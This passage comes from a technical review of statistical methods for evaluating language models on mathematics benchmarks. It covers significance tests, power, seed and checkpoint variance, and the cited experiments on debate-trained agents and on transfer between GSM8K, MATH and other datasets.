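or 4.4 points. Pairing has removed more than a third of the error at no cost, but a gap of 6 points is still only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

Because A and B had different results on only 20 problems, an exact test is safer than the normal approximation. The 80 problems on which they had the same result don't help decide which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 20 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 13 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.13, and including equally lopsided results in B's favour doubles it to 0.26. This is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good systems. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

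A Bayesian analysis of the same table, with a uniform prior over the four possible outcomes, gives a probability of about 90% that A is better. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.26, which is not the probability that the systems are equal. The 90% includes cases where A is only trivially better, and it relies on a prior in which A was as likely to be better as worse. Someone who doubted from the start that the difference between A and B could matter would end up less confident. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian analysis for small tests because, in their simulations, the usual paired formula also gave intervals that were too narrow.

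### How many problems it takes

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. To count as significant, a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. If *v* is the variance of the difference on one problem and *δ* is the true gap, the number of problems needed is

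$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

In the worked case, *v* is 0.196 and *δ* is 0.06, so the test would need roughly 430 problems. With 100 problems, a true gap of 6 points would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

Detecting a smaller gap between two systems takes many more problems. If the systems disagree on a fifth of the problems, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 1,740 problems, more than GSM8K's test set contains. With 100 problems, the smallest gap the test would detect that often is about 12 points.

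In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and so advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The example is optimistic for mathematics because it assumes that the researcher can obtain a model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. Researchers can do this for some multiple-choice questions, but not for problems that need written reasoning. With one graded answer per question and the same assumptions about difficulty, the formula gives almost 3,900 questions.

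### Applying this to the MATH-trained agents

The next table compares the MATH-trained agents with each of the five other systems on GSM8K. The p-values are calculated as if the scores came from separate tests, because a paired comparison needs results for individual problems.

| Compared with | Lead on 100 problems | p | Lead on 1,000 problems | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, one answer | 10.0 | 0.16 | 10.9 | <0.001 |
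| Majority vote | 5.0 | 0.48 | 7.4 | <0.001 |
| Debate | 3.0 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| STaR | 6.0 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| Majority FT | 9.0 | 0.20 | 6.9 | 0.002 |

On 100 problems, none of the leads is significant, not even the 10-point lead over a single answer from the base model. The larger test gives good evidence that the agents beat four of the five systems, but not that they beat untrained debate, the comparison that measures the transfer gain.

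Pairing could change that last conclusion. A lead of 33 would be significant only if the trained and untrained debaters disagreed on fewer than about 280 of the 1,000 problems. Two unrelated systems with these scores would disagree on about 500. Both groups are copies of Mistral, and the training was light, so they probably disagreed much less often. But a model that solves about half the problems will often solve one on one attempt and fail it on the next, so even identical systems would disagree on some. The 3.3-point gain is therefore close to the threshold for significance. It is somewhat more likely to be real than not, but the total scores aren't enough to settle it.

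### Checking printed error bars

Readers can check a published standard error if the paper states the accuracy and the number of problems. The main results table in the paper by Subramaniam and colleagues reports an accuracy of 52.6 ± 1.26 for untrained Mistral debate on GSM8K. According to the caption, the second number is a standard error and the test had 500 problems. At that accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of 2.23 for 500 problems, and an error of 1.26 would require about 1,570.

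Some other entries match the formula, such as 75.0 ± 1.94 for a single answer from LLaMA-3. The table reports an accuracy of 88.6% on 500 GSM8K problems twice, once with a standard error of 1.42, which matches the formula, and once with 1.77.

The size of the error bars affects the conclusions. Training on GSM8K itself put the Mistral agents 5.8 points above untrained debate. If the tests are treated as separate, the p-value for that gap is about 0.02 with the printed standard errors and about 0.06 with standard errors from the formula.

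According to the caption, GPT-3.5's GSM8K results come from 1,000 problems "to construct nonoverlapping confidence bars". If the bars show one standard error, a lack of overlap is weak evidence that the scores differ. Two bars of equal length stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds twice the standard error of each score. If the tests are separate, a gap of that size is only 1.4 times its own standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.16.

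### Variation between training runs

With more test problems, we can measure one trained model more precisely, but a claim that training on MATH helps on GSM8K is about the training method. The same method can produce quite different models because finetuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called the seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, finetuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks trying to improve a disappointing accuracy by building five more sets of training data. Then they ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain.

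Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds. They calculated that detecting a 3.2-point effect with 90% power would take about 40 training runs of each method, which was beyond their resources. They caution that three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and that two of the three gave nearly the same result, so the pattern looks more like an occasional bad run than a steady spread.

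*Projected Distillation* (2026) reports an even wider spread. Three models trained on mathematics with the same method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, while repeated tests of a single model typically varied by about 0.6 points. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), with a more ordinary standard deviation of 5 points, it takes 16 seeds to establish a 5-point gain from RL, 44 to establish a 3-point gain and about 99 to establish a 2-point gain.

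Results varied far less between runs in other experiments. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), three GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH-500. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) scored 87.2%, 87.7% and 87.1% on MATH-500. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found differences of about 2 points between near-identical RL runs on software tasks, and attributed most of the variation on individual benchmarks to noise in the tests.

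Confirming a transfer gain of 3.3 points would take two or three runs if the standard deviation were 0.3 points, but about 28 runs of each method for 80% power if it were 4.4 points. The Mistral agents' standard deviation is probably closer to 0.3 points, because their training was too light to change the weights much. But this is a guess, and the published examples differ too much to assume a figure without measuring it.

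### Variation between tests of the same model

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between repeats. Scores varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, competition sets with 30 and 40 problems. On AIME, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

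Larger tests average out this kind of noise. In the standardized results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 84.9% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Three models called Open-RS, trained from it with RL, were originally reported to gain 10 to 15 points on competition problems. In the repeated tests they averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME, which is not a significant improvement over the original model.

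The 0.3 points for MATH-500 cover only part of the uncertainty, because all the repeats used the same 500 problems. They don't measure how much the score would vary with different problems, which the standard error formula puts at 1.6 points. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which repeated tests on 600 GSM8K problems with five seeds, warns that the spread between seeds is not a threshold for significance.

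Asking for several answers to each problem reduces the error by a limited amount. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of problems and a part from the randomness of the answers. If the model's chance of success on a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the choice of problems contributes 1/12 and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Averaging over *K* answers per problem divides only the contribution from randomness by *K*. Two answers per problem therefore cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

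Temperature controls how freely the model picks less likely tokens. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from problem to problem. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and still found variation between runs at temperature zero.

Some differences in test conditions shift the whole score, so adding more problems won't average them out. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the temperature, the wording of the prompt and the maximum length of an answer. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. A researcher measuring a transfer gain therefore can't copy the base model's score from another paper.

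### Choosing checkpoints and comparing several baselines

Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and the researcher has to pick one. Chang, Zhang and Wu examined 75 finetuning runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of them on mathematics with GSM8K or MATH-500 as the test. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain from training on MATH in the transfer experiment.

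Chang and colleagues split the test problems in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other, so nearly all of its apparent advantage was luck. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the best score on the target dataset and then reports that score will overstate the transfer gain. The test is also no longer strictly zero-shot, because the researcher has used the target data. Chang and colleagues found that choosing with separate data avoided this overstatement but brought no clear improvement over keeping the final checkpoint.

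Comparing several systems creates a similar problem. If six equally good systems are tested, the one the paper proposes has a one-in-six chance of coming first. With five independent comparisons at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For the five comparisons on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the threshold becomes 0.01, so the lead over STaR, with a p-value of 0.02, is no longer significant unless a paired test brings the p-value below that threshold.

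Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons if they claim that a method beats *at least one* of five baselines, because any of the five leads could arise by chance. They don't need the correction if they claim that it beats *all* five, but then each lead has to be significant on its own. The MATH-trained agents came first in both tests, but without paired results, their lead over untrained debate does not meet this standard.

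## Other experiments with groups of trained agents

The MATH-trained agents' 3.3-point lead over untrained debate, if real, could come from two abilities. Individual skill is how well an agent solves problems on its own. Collaboration skill is how well it uses the other agents' answers, for example by dropping a wrong answer after reading a right one, or keeping a right answer when the others disagree. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) treats the two as separate and trains a single model in both.

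Scores for each turn of a debate help to tell them apart. At turn 1 the agents haven't seen each other's work, so a vote on their first answers shows how well they do alone. From then on,

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{turn 1 accuracy} + \text{share corrected} - \text{share spoiled}$$

where a problem is corrected if the vote goes from wrong to right, and spoiled if it goes from right to wrong. For the MATH-trained agents, Subramaniam and colleagues don't report the vote on the first answers. If it was about 3 points higher than the untrained agents' vote, the training mostly improved individual skill. If it was no higher, the agents had become better at revising.

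### MAPoRL: training only the revisions

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, used RL to train copies of Phi-3 to debate. Two copies debated each question for three turns. The reward came from a verifier, a separate network trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

One version of the reward also gives an agent credit for what its answer leads to. Write *v*ₜ,ₐ for the verifier's score for agent *a* at turn *t*, with *A* agents and *T* turns. If all turns count equally, the reward is

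$$R_{t,a} = \frac{1}{T-t+1}\left(v_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} v_{t',j}\right)$$

Suppose an agent's answer at turn 2 of 3 scores 0.2, but the answers at turn 3 average 0.8. The reward for the turn 2 answer is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, so a poor answer that leads to good ones is still rewarded. The appendix mentions a simpler reward that averages only the agent's own scores, and it is unclear which reward produced the transfer results.

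Park and colleagues trained some agents on 12,800 questions from ANLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, and others on 12,800 synthetic word problems modelled on GSM8K. They then tested the ANLI-trained agents on 1,319 GSM8K problems and the others on 1,200 ANLI questions, with three agents debating for three turns. The table shows accuracy in percent, with p-values calculated as if the trained and untrained agents had answered separate sets of questions.

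| Training → test | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI → GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| | p | – | 0.18 | <0.001 |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| | p | – | 0.52 | 0.06 |

The turn 1 scores are identical because Park and colleagues started training at turn 2, so untrained Phi-3 gives the first answers in both groups. The later gaps must therefore come from the revisions. The 8-point gap on GSM8K is far larger than chance would explain. The 3.9-point gap on ANLI is borderline, though it might well be significant in a paired comparison, since both groups start from the same answers. Neither p-value accounts for variation between training runs.

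The turn 3 scores alone make the training look more helpful than it was. On GSM8K, the trained agents improved by 4.3 points after turn 1, while the untrained agents got 3.7 points worse, so nearly half of the 8-point gap comes from the untrained agents' decline. If the untrained agents had stopped after turn 2, the gap would have been 3.2 points (p = 0.07). On ANLI, it would have been 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

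The untrained agents may have got worse partly because of the prompt. It includes an instruction to "avoid repeating the same answer you or other agents have already provided", so an agent that obeyed would have to abandon a correct answer already given. If training taught the agents to ignore this instruction, the improvement would look like better collaboration.

Park and colleagues also checked whether training had improved individual skill, by giving the trained models GSM8K questions with no debate to read. Untrained Phi-3 scored 60.9%, and the models trained for turns 2 and 3 scored 60.4% and 61.1%. Scores on ANLI also barely changed. This is good evidence that the agents didn't become better at solving problems on their own, although the models were tested on the same kind of task they were trained on.

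### Collaboration, or reading a score?

It is less clear that the agents learned to collaborate. In the debates, each agent sees the verifier's score next to every answer, including its own, and the verifier judges about 90% of GSM8K solutions correctly. An agent could do well by copying the answer with the highest score. This strategy would transfer easily from ANLI to GSM8K but would be useless in debates without a verifier, such as those between the Mistral agents.

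The GSM8K verifier probably supplied the scores for the GSM8K test. If so, the test also wasn't fully zero-shot, because the debating agents, which had never trained on GSM8K, received scores from a network that had. Park and colleagues trained that verifier on solutions to 7,463 GSM8K training problems, labelled with the help of the true answers.

In one of the printed debates, all three trained agents corrected their answers without copying. A serum makes a person grow an arm every three days and a leg every five days, and the question is how many limbs grow in fifteen days. The agents first answered 2, 12 and 4, with scores below 0.17. At turn 2 they all answered 8, which is correct (five arms plus three legs). None of them could have copied 8, because no agent had given that answer before. They may have learned from each other's partial work, since two of the wrong solutions included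 the right numbers of arms and legs. Or they may have learned to start again after a low score, which doesn't require other agents. To find out, Park and colleagues could test a trained agent that sees only its own previous answer and score.

Park and colleagues collected 12,800 debates between untrained agents and used the best 1,280 for supervised finetuning. Accuracy at turn 3 fell by 11.4 points, to 52.5%. Subramaniam and colleagues got improvements from supervised finetuning on debates, but they used much lighter training and separate data for each agent.

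### Debate, Train, Evolve: one model trained on debates

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, used debates to train a model that answers alone. As in the Mistral experiment, the label *y*\* for each training question is the answer that a debate settles on. The model then trains with GRPO on the reward

$$r = 2\,[y = y^*] + 0.5\,[\text{correct format}] + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

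where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and |*y*| is the length of the response in tokens. Up to a third of the reward is for format and brevity.

The trained model is tested without partners, so any skill that transfers must be individual. The next table shows accuracy before and after training on GSM8K. GSM-Plus contains altered, mostly harder versions of GSM8K problems. ARC has an easy and a challenging set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

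| Model | GSM-Plus | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 42.0 → 51.2 | 86.6 → 85.0 | 69.2 → 69.9 | 66.5 → 64.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61.8 → 65.5 | 92.7 → 93.9 | 83.5 → 84.3 | 72.7 → 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.6 → 69.6 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 87.2 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 71.8 → 73.5 | 95.7 → 98.2 | 90.3 → 93.7 | 82.4 → 83.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 45.7 → 52.4 | 84.6 → 87.1 | 73.1 → 72.0 | 65.0 → 68.1 |
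| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.6 → 63.8 | 89.1 → 93.0 | 77.7 → 84.4 | 73.0 → 74.1 |

Training on GSM8K raised scores by an average of 5.1 points on GSM-Plus (the paper's text gives 5.8, which doesn't match its table), 1.7 on ARC-Easy, 2.5 on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. If the scores are treated as separate tests, the gain is significant for four of the six models on GSM-Plus, three on ARC-Challenge and one on CommonsenseQA. Training on GSM-Plus itself added 8.9 points on that dataset, so training on GSM8K produced a little over half that gain.

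Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the method teaches general habits of reasoning, such as breaking a calculation into parts and keeping track of units. That is plausible for GSM-Plus, but not for the science questions. After training on GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 4.5 points on ARC-Challenge, but its accuracy on GSM8K itself fell from 90.7% to 88.3%, so better mathematical reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain in science. Training on ARC-Challenge itself helped the six models only slightly more than training on GSM8K did, by an average of 3.2 points compared with 2.5. Most of the ARC gain probably comes from something that doesn't depend on the subject, perhaps the reward for format.

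The results also depend heavily on the training settings. Llama-3.1 8B scored 86.8% on GSM8K after 2,000 training steps and 0.15% after 10,000 steps at the same temperature. Most of the published scores for training and testing on the same dataset match the highest test-set score among six settings, so they are probably somewhat too high. The transfer gains could be just as sensitive to the settings.

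Srivastava and colleagues also let the trained models debate. Before training on GSM-Plus, Llama-3.1 8B scored 55.6% alone and 60.8% in debate. After training, it scored 66.2% alone and 65.9% in debate, so debating no longer helped. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the benefit of debate shrank from 5.6 points to 2.3. Individual training can evidently provide much of the benefit of debate, as it did for the Mistral agents trained on GSM8K. A group's final score may therefore barely change even when each member improves a lot.

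### DEAR: training the controller and leaving the models alone

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Group Perspective Matters*. Their system, DEAR, leaves the language models unchanged and trains only the rules of the debate. After each round, a small controller selects which of the other agents' answers each agent reads and sets how random that agent's next answer will be.

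The controller never sees the question. It works from numbers measuring how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. If *e*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between agents *i* and *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are *V* agents, the controller receives

$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}$$

With three agents, suppose agent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with agent 2 and 0.6 with agent 3. The weights for agents 2 and 3 are then 0.20 and 0.13, and the remaining 0.67 is the uncertainty *u*. The part of the controller that chooses what the agents read takes in 21 such numbers, including labels for the agents, and makes six yes-or-no decisions. It trains on whether the group's final answer is correct. It can't learn mathematics this way, so anything it transfers to another dataset has to be about running a debate.

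Wu and colleagues trained one controller on GSM8K and another on ARC-Challenge, and tested both with GPT-4o-mini as the debating model. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger, more awkward numbers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Ordinary debate | Controller trained on GSM8K | Controller trained on ARC-Challenge |
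| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 54.8 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 79.8 | 76.0 |

The paper's "in domain" results for TruthfulQA and GPQA come from the controller trained on ARC-Challenge, so they show the effect of training on another question-answering dataset. Neither result is a baseline from a controller trained on the dataset it was tested on.

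The evidence for transfer from GSM8K to question answering is weak. Wu and colleagues tested on 400 questions from TruthfulQA and 150 from GPQA, and the differences from ordinary debate have p-values of about 0.20 and 0.4. Some methods without training did about as well. Debate among agents given different perspectives scored 77.8% on TruthfulQA, and a vote among 16 independent answers scored 44.0% on GPQA. The evidence for transfer in the other direction is much stronger. The controller trained on science questions beat ordinary debate by 9.7 points on GSM-Hard and 11.2 on MATH-500, and with 400 problems in each test, both gains are well beyond chance.

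However, the comparison with ordinary debate doesn't isolate the effect of training, because DEAR also uses its own prompts, including one that makes an agent recheck its work alone when the controller hides the other agents' answers. The transfer test lacks the proper baseline, which is DEAR with an untrained controller that makes random choices. Some of the gain could also come from the controller finding a good level of randomness for the answers, which has little to do with which agents see which answers.

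Wu and colleagues measured collaboration more directly in another experiment, with Qwen3-8B. They counted how often an agent with a right answer switched to a wrong majority, and how often an agent with a wrong answer switched to a right one. On MATH-500, the controller trained on GSM8K cut the first rate from 51.4% to 18.3% and raised the second from 73.9% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. The two rates are more informative than accuracy, because an agent could make both high by always following the majority, or both low by never following it. The controller improved both. However, GSM8K and MATH-500 are both mathematics datasets, so they differ less from each other than GSM8K does from TruthfulQA.

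### Rewarding agents only for what they add

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, built the distinction between the two skills into the reward. Their critics read the answers of three generation agents and then write their own. Leaving aside a small term for length, a critic's training signal is

$$A = 2\,(\text{correct} - \text{share of generation agents that were correct})$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If one of the three was right, a correct critic gets 1.33. If all three were right, it gets 0 for agreeing and −2 for spoiling the answer. Individual skill still helps the critic, but it earns the most on problems where the first answers were wrong.

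After training on a general collection of mathematics problems, agents built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% across five other mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for the base model. Pulici and colleagues found that the critic agents improved on the first answers at a higher rate than any other model they tested. DeepScaleR, a version of the same base model trained to solve problems alone, still averaged 44.3%, so a group can have higher final accuracy without being better at using each other's answers. But DeepScaleR had much more training data, and its developers trained all of its weights instead of a small add-on, so the comparison doesn't show that training for collaboration is the worse method.

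## Controlled experiments within mathematics

The effect of the training data is easier to isolate when a model answers alone than when it takes part in a debate. Researchers train copies of one model on different sets of mathematics problems and test every copy on the same target dataset. Early experiments mostly varied the difficulty of the training problems, and some recent ones vary the topic and the solution method instead.

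### The 2024 claims about easy and hard problems

Hase and colleagues found easy training data nearly as good as hard data. They counted a GSM8K problem as easy if its solution takes two or three steps and as hard if it takes six or more. Easy problems worked well when eight were included in the prompt of Llama-2 70B, but less well when the model was finetuned on 160. The researchers think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, so the difficulty of the examples hardly matters. But difficulty mattered more when the gap between training and test questions was large. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain from college-level examples, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

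*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared models finetuned on levels 1 to 3 of MATH with models finetuned on all five levels. On MATH-500, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% after the easy training and 35.4% after the full training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% and 31.4%. With 500 test problems, neither difference is statistically significant. The test also includes all five levels, and nearly half of MATH is at levels 1 to 3, so the loss on the hard problems could be larger than these overall scores show.

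Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions, using only easy problems, and used it to choose among many solutions to each test problem. With this selection, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%, well above its accuracy with a single answer. The ability to recognize a correct step may transfer to harder problems more easily than the ability to produce one.

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) favoured hard training data. It pairs each hard problem with an easier one and defines a consistency score,

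$$\text{consistency} = P(\text{easy problem right} \mid \text{hard problem right})$$

GPT-4 had the highest score, 92.2%, so it failed about one in thirteen of the easy problems whose harder counterparts it could solve. Models were more consistent after training on hard data than on easy data.

These findings are compatible because consistency and accuracy are different measures. A model that solves only 10 of 100 hard problems and the easy partners of those 10 is perfectly consistent, even if it fails the other 90 easy problems. Hard training data could therefore make a model more consistent without producing a larger transfer gain on easy problems.

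### Rating difficulty by how models perform

The 2024 papers mostly used human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of steps. Kordi and colleagues rated problems with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, and treated language models as the students. Each model *j* has an ability θⱼ and each problem *i* a difficulty βᵢ, and the probability of a correct answer is

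$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 88% if the model's ability is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower.

Kordi and colleagues fitted the models' abilities and the problems' difficulties to results from a public leaderboard. They had answers from 5,870 models on GSM8K's test problems, and from 4,437 models on 1,324 level 5 problems in MATH. If every model attempts every problem, the Rasch model ranks the problems by how many models failed them. There were enough models that the ranking barely changed when Kordi and colleagues used a random quarter of them.

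They used the rankings to divide each dataset into ten equal bins for their transfer experiment. Finetuning on one bin helped less the further away the test bin was. The experiment covered seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the results depended partly on the model. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models improved moderately across the bins, while the Llama models did not improve in most of them.

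Each GSM8K bin has only about 132 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points at 80% accuracy, and Kordi and colleagues used a single seed. The result for any single pair of bins is therefore weak evidence. The general pattern is better supported because it recurs across models and datasets.

The experiment doesn't refute Hase and colleagues, though, because it has no target-trained baseline. The bins come from the test sets, so a model trained on a bin can't be tested fairly on it. Suppose training on hard problems would have raised accuracy on other hard problems by one point. Easy training that achieved the same gain would have a recovered share of 100%, but it would look like almost no transfer in these results. This could easily happen with the models Kordi and colleagues chose, which had already been finetuned to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues mainly used a pretrained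 model without such finetuning, which had more to gain from any examples.

The MATH results also depend on who wrote the solutions. When Kordi and colleagues finetuned models on MATH's own solutions, every model did worse than before. They replaced these with correct solutions sampled from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Sun and colleagues had also avoided the original solutions, because those solutions skip steps and are hard for a model to imitate. A disappointing result from supervised finetuning on MATH may therefore be due more to the solutions than to the problems.

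Kordi and colleagues never trained on one dataset and tested on another. They also rated each dataset separately, so their ratings cannot be used to compare the easiest bin of MATH, which still consists of level 5 problems, with the hardest bin of GSM8K.

### When GSM8K was the better training set for MATH

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, compared training on GSM8K with training on MATH. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, first with a short stage of supervised finetuning and then with GRPO. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Some models trained on GSM8K, some on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, and some on all five levels. The MATH problems came from four of the dataset's seven subjects. They tested the models on the 1,892 MATH test problems in those subjects that have whole numbers or fractions as answers.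 The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model size | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on MATH levels 1–3 | Trained on MATH levels 1–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 16.3 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 44.6 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.1 | 50.4 | 51.2 |

The two larger models did better on MATH after training on GSM8K than after training on MATH itself. If the scores came from separate tests, the p-value would be about 0.001 for the 5.2-point lead at 1.5 billion parameters and about 0.07 for the 2.9-point lead over full MATH training at 3 billion.

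According to Yadav and colleagues, the smallest model needs training on the target dataset. But the 16.3% is probably a mistake. This model's scores in the paper's breakdown by subject and level average 24.6%, which would put GSM8K first at all three sizes. The same calculation reproduces the table's other eight scores to the decimal.

The advantage of GSM8K training came from algebra, with results about equal on the other subjects combined. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GSM8K-trained model scored 59.5% in algebra, compared with 49.8% and 48.2% for the two MATH-trained models. On geometry, number theory, and counting and probability together, the three models scored 31.4%, 30.3% and 30.8%. The pattern was similar at 3 billion parameters, where GSM8K training was 6.7 points better than full MATH training in algebra and 0.4 points worse on the other subjects combined.

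Restricting the test to numeric answers favours training on GSM8K, because a model that trains on MATH also practises giving algebraic expressions, which this test doesn't require. The restriction is reasonable for comparing how well the models reason, but the results don't show that GSM8K is the better preparation for MATH as a whole.

The training settings also differed. Training on GSM8K used a learning rate more than three times as high, went through the problems twice instead of once, and had a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The GSM8K models may have learned more simply because of these settings.

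The two rewards also differed. For MATH, Yadav and colleagues gave a correct answer 3 points at level 1 and 8 at level 5, to make hard problems count for more. But GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of attempts at the same problem. If attempts are marked only right or wrong, the standardized scores are the same whether a correct answer earns 3 points or 8, so the weighting probably had little effect.

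The 6-point penalty for a missing answer mattered more. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a level 5 problem. Three give wrong answers (−2.3 each), and one runs out of space before giving any answer (−6, leaving aside smaller penalties). The wrong answers each get a score of +0.58 and the unfinished one gets −1.73, so training makes the wrong solutions more likely because they contain an answer. In the GSM8K reward, the penalty for a wrong number depends on how far off it is. An answer that is off by 10% loses 0.75 points and one that is off by 100% loses 3, so even a group of wrong answers provides some information about the arithmetic.

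Training also penalized GSM8K solutions longer than 220 tokens. This could have raised scores on MATH, where the models often failed to finish. On the full MATH test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no readable answer to 18.1% of level 5 problems. A model that had learned to write shorter solutions might gain several points there without reasoning any better.

Yadav and colleagues don't give scores on the numeric problems for the models before RL, so the transfer gain is unknown. GSM8K may have helped a lot, or training on MATH may have done some harm. Harm is realistic if the supervised stage used MATH's own solutions, given what happened when Kordi and colleagues used them. Yadav and colleagues also report no repeated training runs. The lead at 1.5 billion parameters is large compared with the variation between GRPO runs in some experiments but not others.

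Adding the hard problems in MATH to the training set brought little or no benefit. On all 2,680 test problems in the four subjects, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% after training on levels 1 to 3 and 36.6% after training on all five. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% and 47.0%. Training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set, gave worse results than training on the full set, so the easy set's advantage didn't come from its size. The likely reason is that small models rarely solve level 5 problems, and GRPO can't teach correct solutions from a group of answers that contains none. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye in which GRPO worked best on the hardest examples. Both findings may be right, since one model may solve a quarter of the time a problem that is hopeless for another.

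### A shared method or a shared topic

Difficulty may also be a poor guide to transfer because it leaves out a problem's topic and solution method. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of these two factors in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. Their main experiment combines two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods.

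Invariant reasoning means finding something that stays the same. For example, if someone writes the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and repeatedly replaces two of them with their difference, this never changes whether the total is odd or even. The total starts at 55, so the last remaining number must be odd. Double counting means counting one collection in two ways. If 10 people each shake hands with 3 others, adding up everyone's handshakes gives 30, but this counts each handshake twice, so there were 15.

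The two topics and two methods make four sets of 500 problems. Take probability problems with invariant solutions as the target:

| | Probability | Combinatorics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Invariant** | Target | Same-method source |
| **Double counting** | Same-topic source | Not used for this target |

Goudarzi and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the same-method source and another on the same-topic source, then compared the two copies' accuracy on the target. They repeated this with each of the four sets as the target, because a single comparison could favor a source that might have clearer solutions and be better for any target.

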